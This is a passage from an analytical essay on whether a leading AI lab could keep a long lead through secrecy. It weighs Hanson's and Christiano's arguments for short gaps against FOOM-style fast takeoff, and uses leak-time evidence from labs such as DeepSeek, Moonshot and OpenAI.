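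A lab that keeps its best system to itself gives up sales, which limits how secretive it can be. It could still persuade investors or a government to pay for results that the public can't see. A lab with large revenue from older models can withhold its best system more easily than one that still depends on each new release.

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument assumed that a leader would hoard its ideas, but he now campaigns for openness. 80,000 Hours describes his plan as slowing down, being "radically transparent" and spreading AI widely, over roughly a decade. Lawfare, which interviewed him about the plan, titled "AI 2040", reports that the United States and China would both open up their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. He proposes openness because it would shorten leads, and he thinks long secret leads are dangerous.

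### Why gaps may stay short

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that no single project is likely to get far ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed and expected what he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining it as a fast, local increase in capability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else. The essays they exchanged, including Hanson's "Shared AI Wins", now fill a book.

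Hanson's main reason is that useful systems tend to improve through many small changes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites living things, industry, and research suggesting that human language and culture came from several modest changes in the brain. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and that researchers kept rediscovering variations on what others had already found.

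How much secrecy lengthens a lead depends on the size of each insight. Suppose a year's threefold improvement consists of 100 small insights, each worth about 1.1%. If rivals find half of them independently and hear about another quarter, they miss 25, which leaves the leader about 1.3 times ahead. If the same improvement is one big insight, the leader is either three times ahead or not ahead at all. If progress comes from many small insights, as Hanson assumes, a leader can keep a large advantage only by protecting a great many of them at once.

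The transformer is the best evidence against Hanson's view, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of a decade's gains to the transformer. But other groups were already close to the same design. Moonshot's progress with Kimi K3 fits Hanson's view better, because the company credits a long list of changes for it.

In a 2023 essay, quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson added that three things are each "quite rare": very uneven advances, technologies that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, all three would coincide once in a thousand cases. A reader of the essay objected that the first two are probably linked, since an AI able to improve itself would produce both. If one of these led to the other half the time, all three would coincide five times as often.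 The percentages are only examples. Hanson's general point depends on treating AI as an ordinary technology.

Some of Hanson's reasons are weaker now than when he gave them. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he answered Bostrom by arguing that humans produce most of the value in innovation, that software is bad at making software, and that it might rival human abilities "in centuries". AI systems now write a good deal of software, including software for AI research. His expectation that rivals will rediscover each other's work doesn't depend on these claims, and automated rediscovery may strengthen it.

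In a section he wrote for Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives an economic reason for short gaps. A small group with a better technology still does less research than the rest of the world, so it usually does best by selling the technology widely. He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need a productivity jump of about 10,000 times to outcompete everyone else. With *g* at 3, that takes a leak time of more than eight years at today's pace, or ten months if research runs ten times as fast. A lab that spends $100 billion would need only about a hundredfold jump, and a leak time of four months at that faster pace would give it a 39-fold one. Christiano's objection is weaker now because leading labs have grown so much since 2014, though efficiency in training a model isn't the same as productivity in the whole economy.

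Grace gives the example of the invention of writing. A lone inventor might reasonably have hoped to gain power by keeping it secret, but would probably have gained more by letting others use it. She also points out that if an AI's maker has sold copies to people with different aims, the AI can be far more capable than everyone else combined without giving its maker control of anything.

Independent discovery is common in science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus and natural selection. The list doesn't show how often this happens, because there is no matching list of discoveries that only one person made. The AI cases, such as the closely related reasoning methods of DeepSeek and Moonshot, have the same weakness.

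Secrecy also has disadvantages for the leader. Bostrom notes that the most talented young researchers gain most from showing their work, so a secretive lab may lose the people who would have made its next discoveries. Kokotajlo adds that a project known to be ahead attracts staff and investment more easily than a hidden one. If rivals respond by hiding their work too, and *g* falls from 3 to 1.7 while the leak time doubles from four months to eight, the leader's advantage stays at about 1.4 and everyone moves more slowly.

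Rivals' secrets also reduce the leader's advantage. If the leader's private ideas are worth a factor of 1.4 and the follower's are worth 1.2, the leader's net advantage from them is less than 1.2. If two closed labs hide equally useful ideas, neither gains an advantage over the other. A closed leader keeps the full benefit of its secrets against a company that publishes most of its methods, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do.

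### What the evidence says about leak time

Aschenbrenner's advantage of 10 to 100 times requires leak times of at least two years. Hanson is right about the near future if leak times only stay within about a year. If AI makes research much faster, leak times must also shrink nearly as fast for him to be right.

The known leak times for AI are all under two years, ranging from almost nothing for DeepMind's scaling result to at least 14 months for OpenAI's work on reasoning. Mansfield's figures for older industries are also under two years. The known cases probably understate leak times, because there may be secrets that nobody outside has heard of, and those would be the longest-lasting.

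Moonshot's progress suggests that missing ideas haven't held followers back much. Its Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute, by Epoch AI's rough estimates. If compute grows twelvefold a year, a lab with equally good algorithms should have needed almost a year to catch up. Moonshot may have had better algorithms than OpenAI used for GPT-5, relied on distillation, or tuned its model to the tests. The compute estimate for GPT-5 could also be far too high. If it is roughly right, the difference in compute is more than enough to explain the lag without secret ideas.

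Nobody has observed how long secrets take to leak when research runs ten times faster. The speed-up would probably affect each route by which ideas travel differently. Staff would change jobs about as often as they do now, so the secrets they take with them would leak no faster. Distillation would depend on how often the leader sold a new model. Independent discovery would speed up only for rivals whose own research had sped up. A leader that stopped selling its best system and let few people see its methods could therefore plausibly keep *T* at several months while research accelerated, and then even a short lead would mean a very large difference in capability.

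The lead over open-weight models has already become shorter in time but larger in capability. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after 14 months, when OpenAI's newest model scored only about 2 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average, but by 8 points. The gap in points more than tripled because the frontier was advancing much faster. However, the scores are uncertain by several points, 2024 was an unusually slow period, and a point may not represent the same difference in capability at both levels.

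Which of the two measures matters depends on what the lead is for. A software company that must fix its products before anyone can download a model able to attack them needs months, and a bigger capability gap doesn't give it more time. In a direct contest, such as one lab's AI attacking a network that another lab's AI defends, the capability gap on that day matters more than how soon the weaker side will close it.
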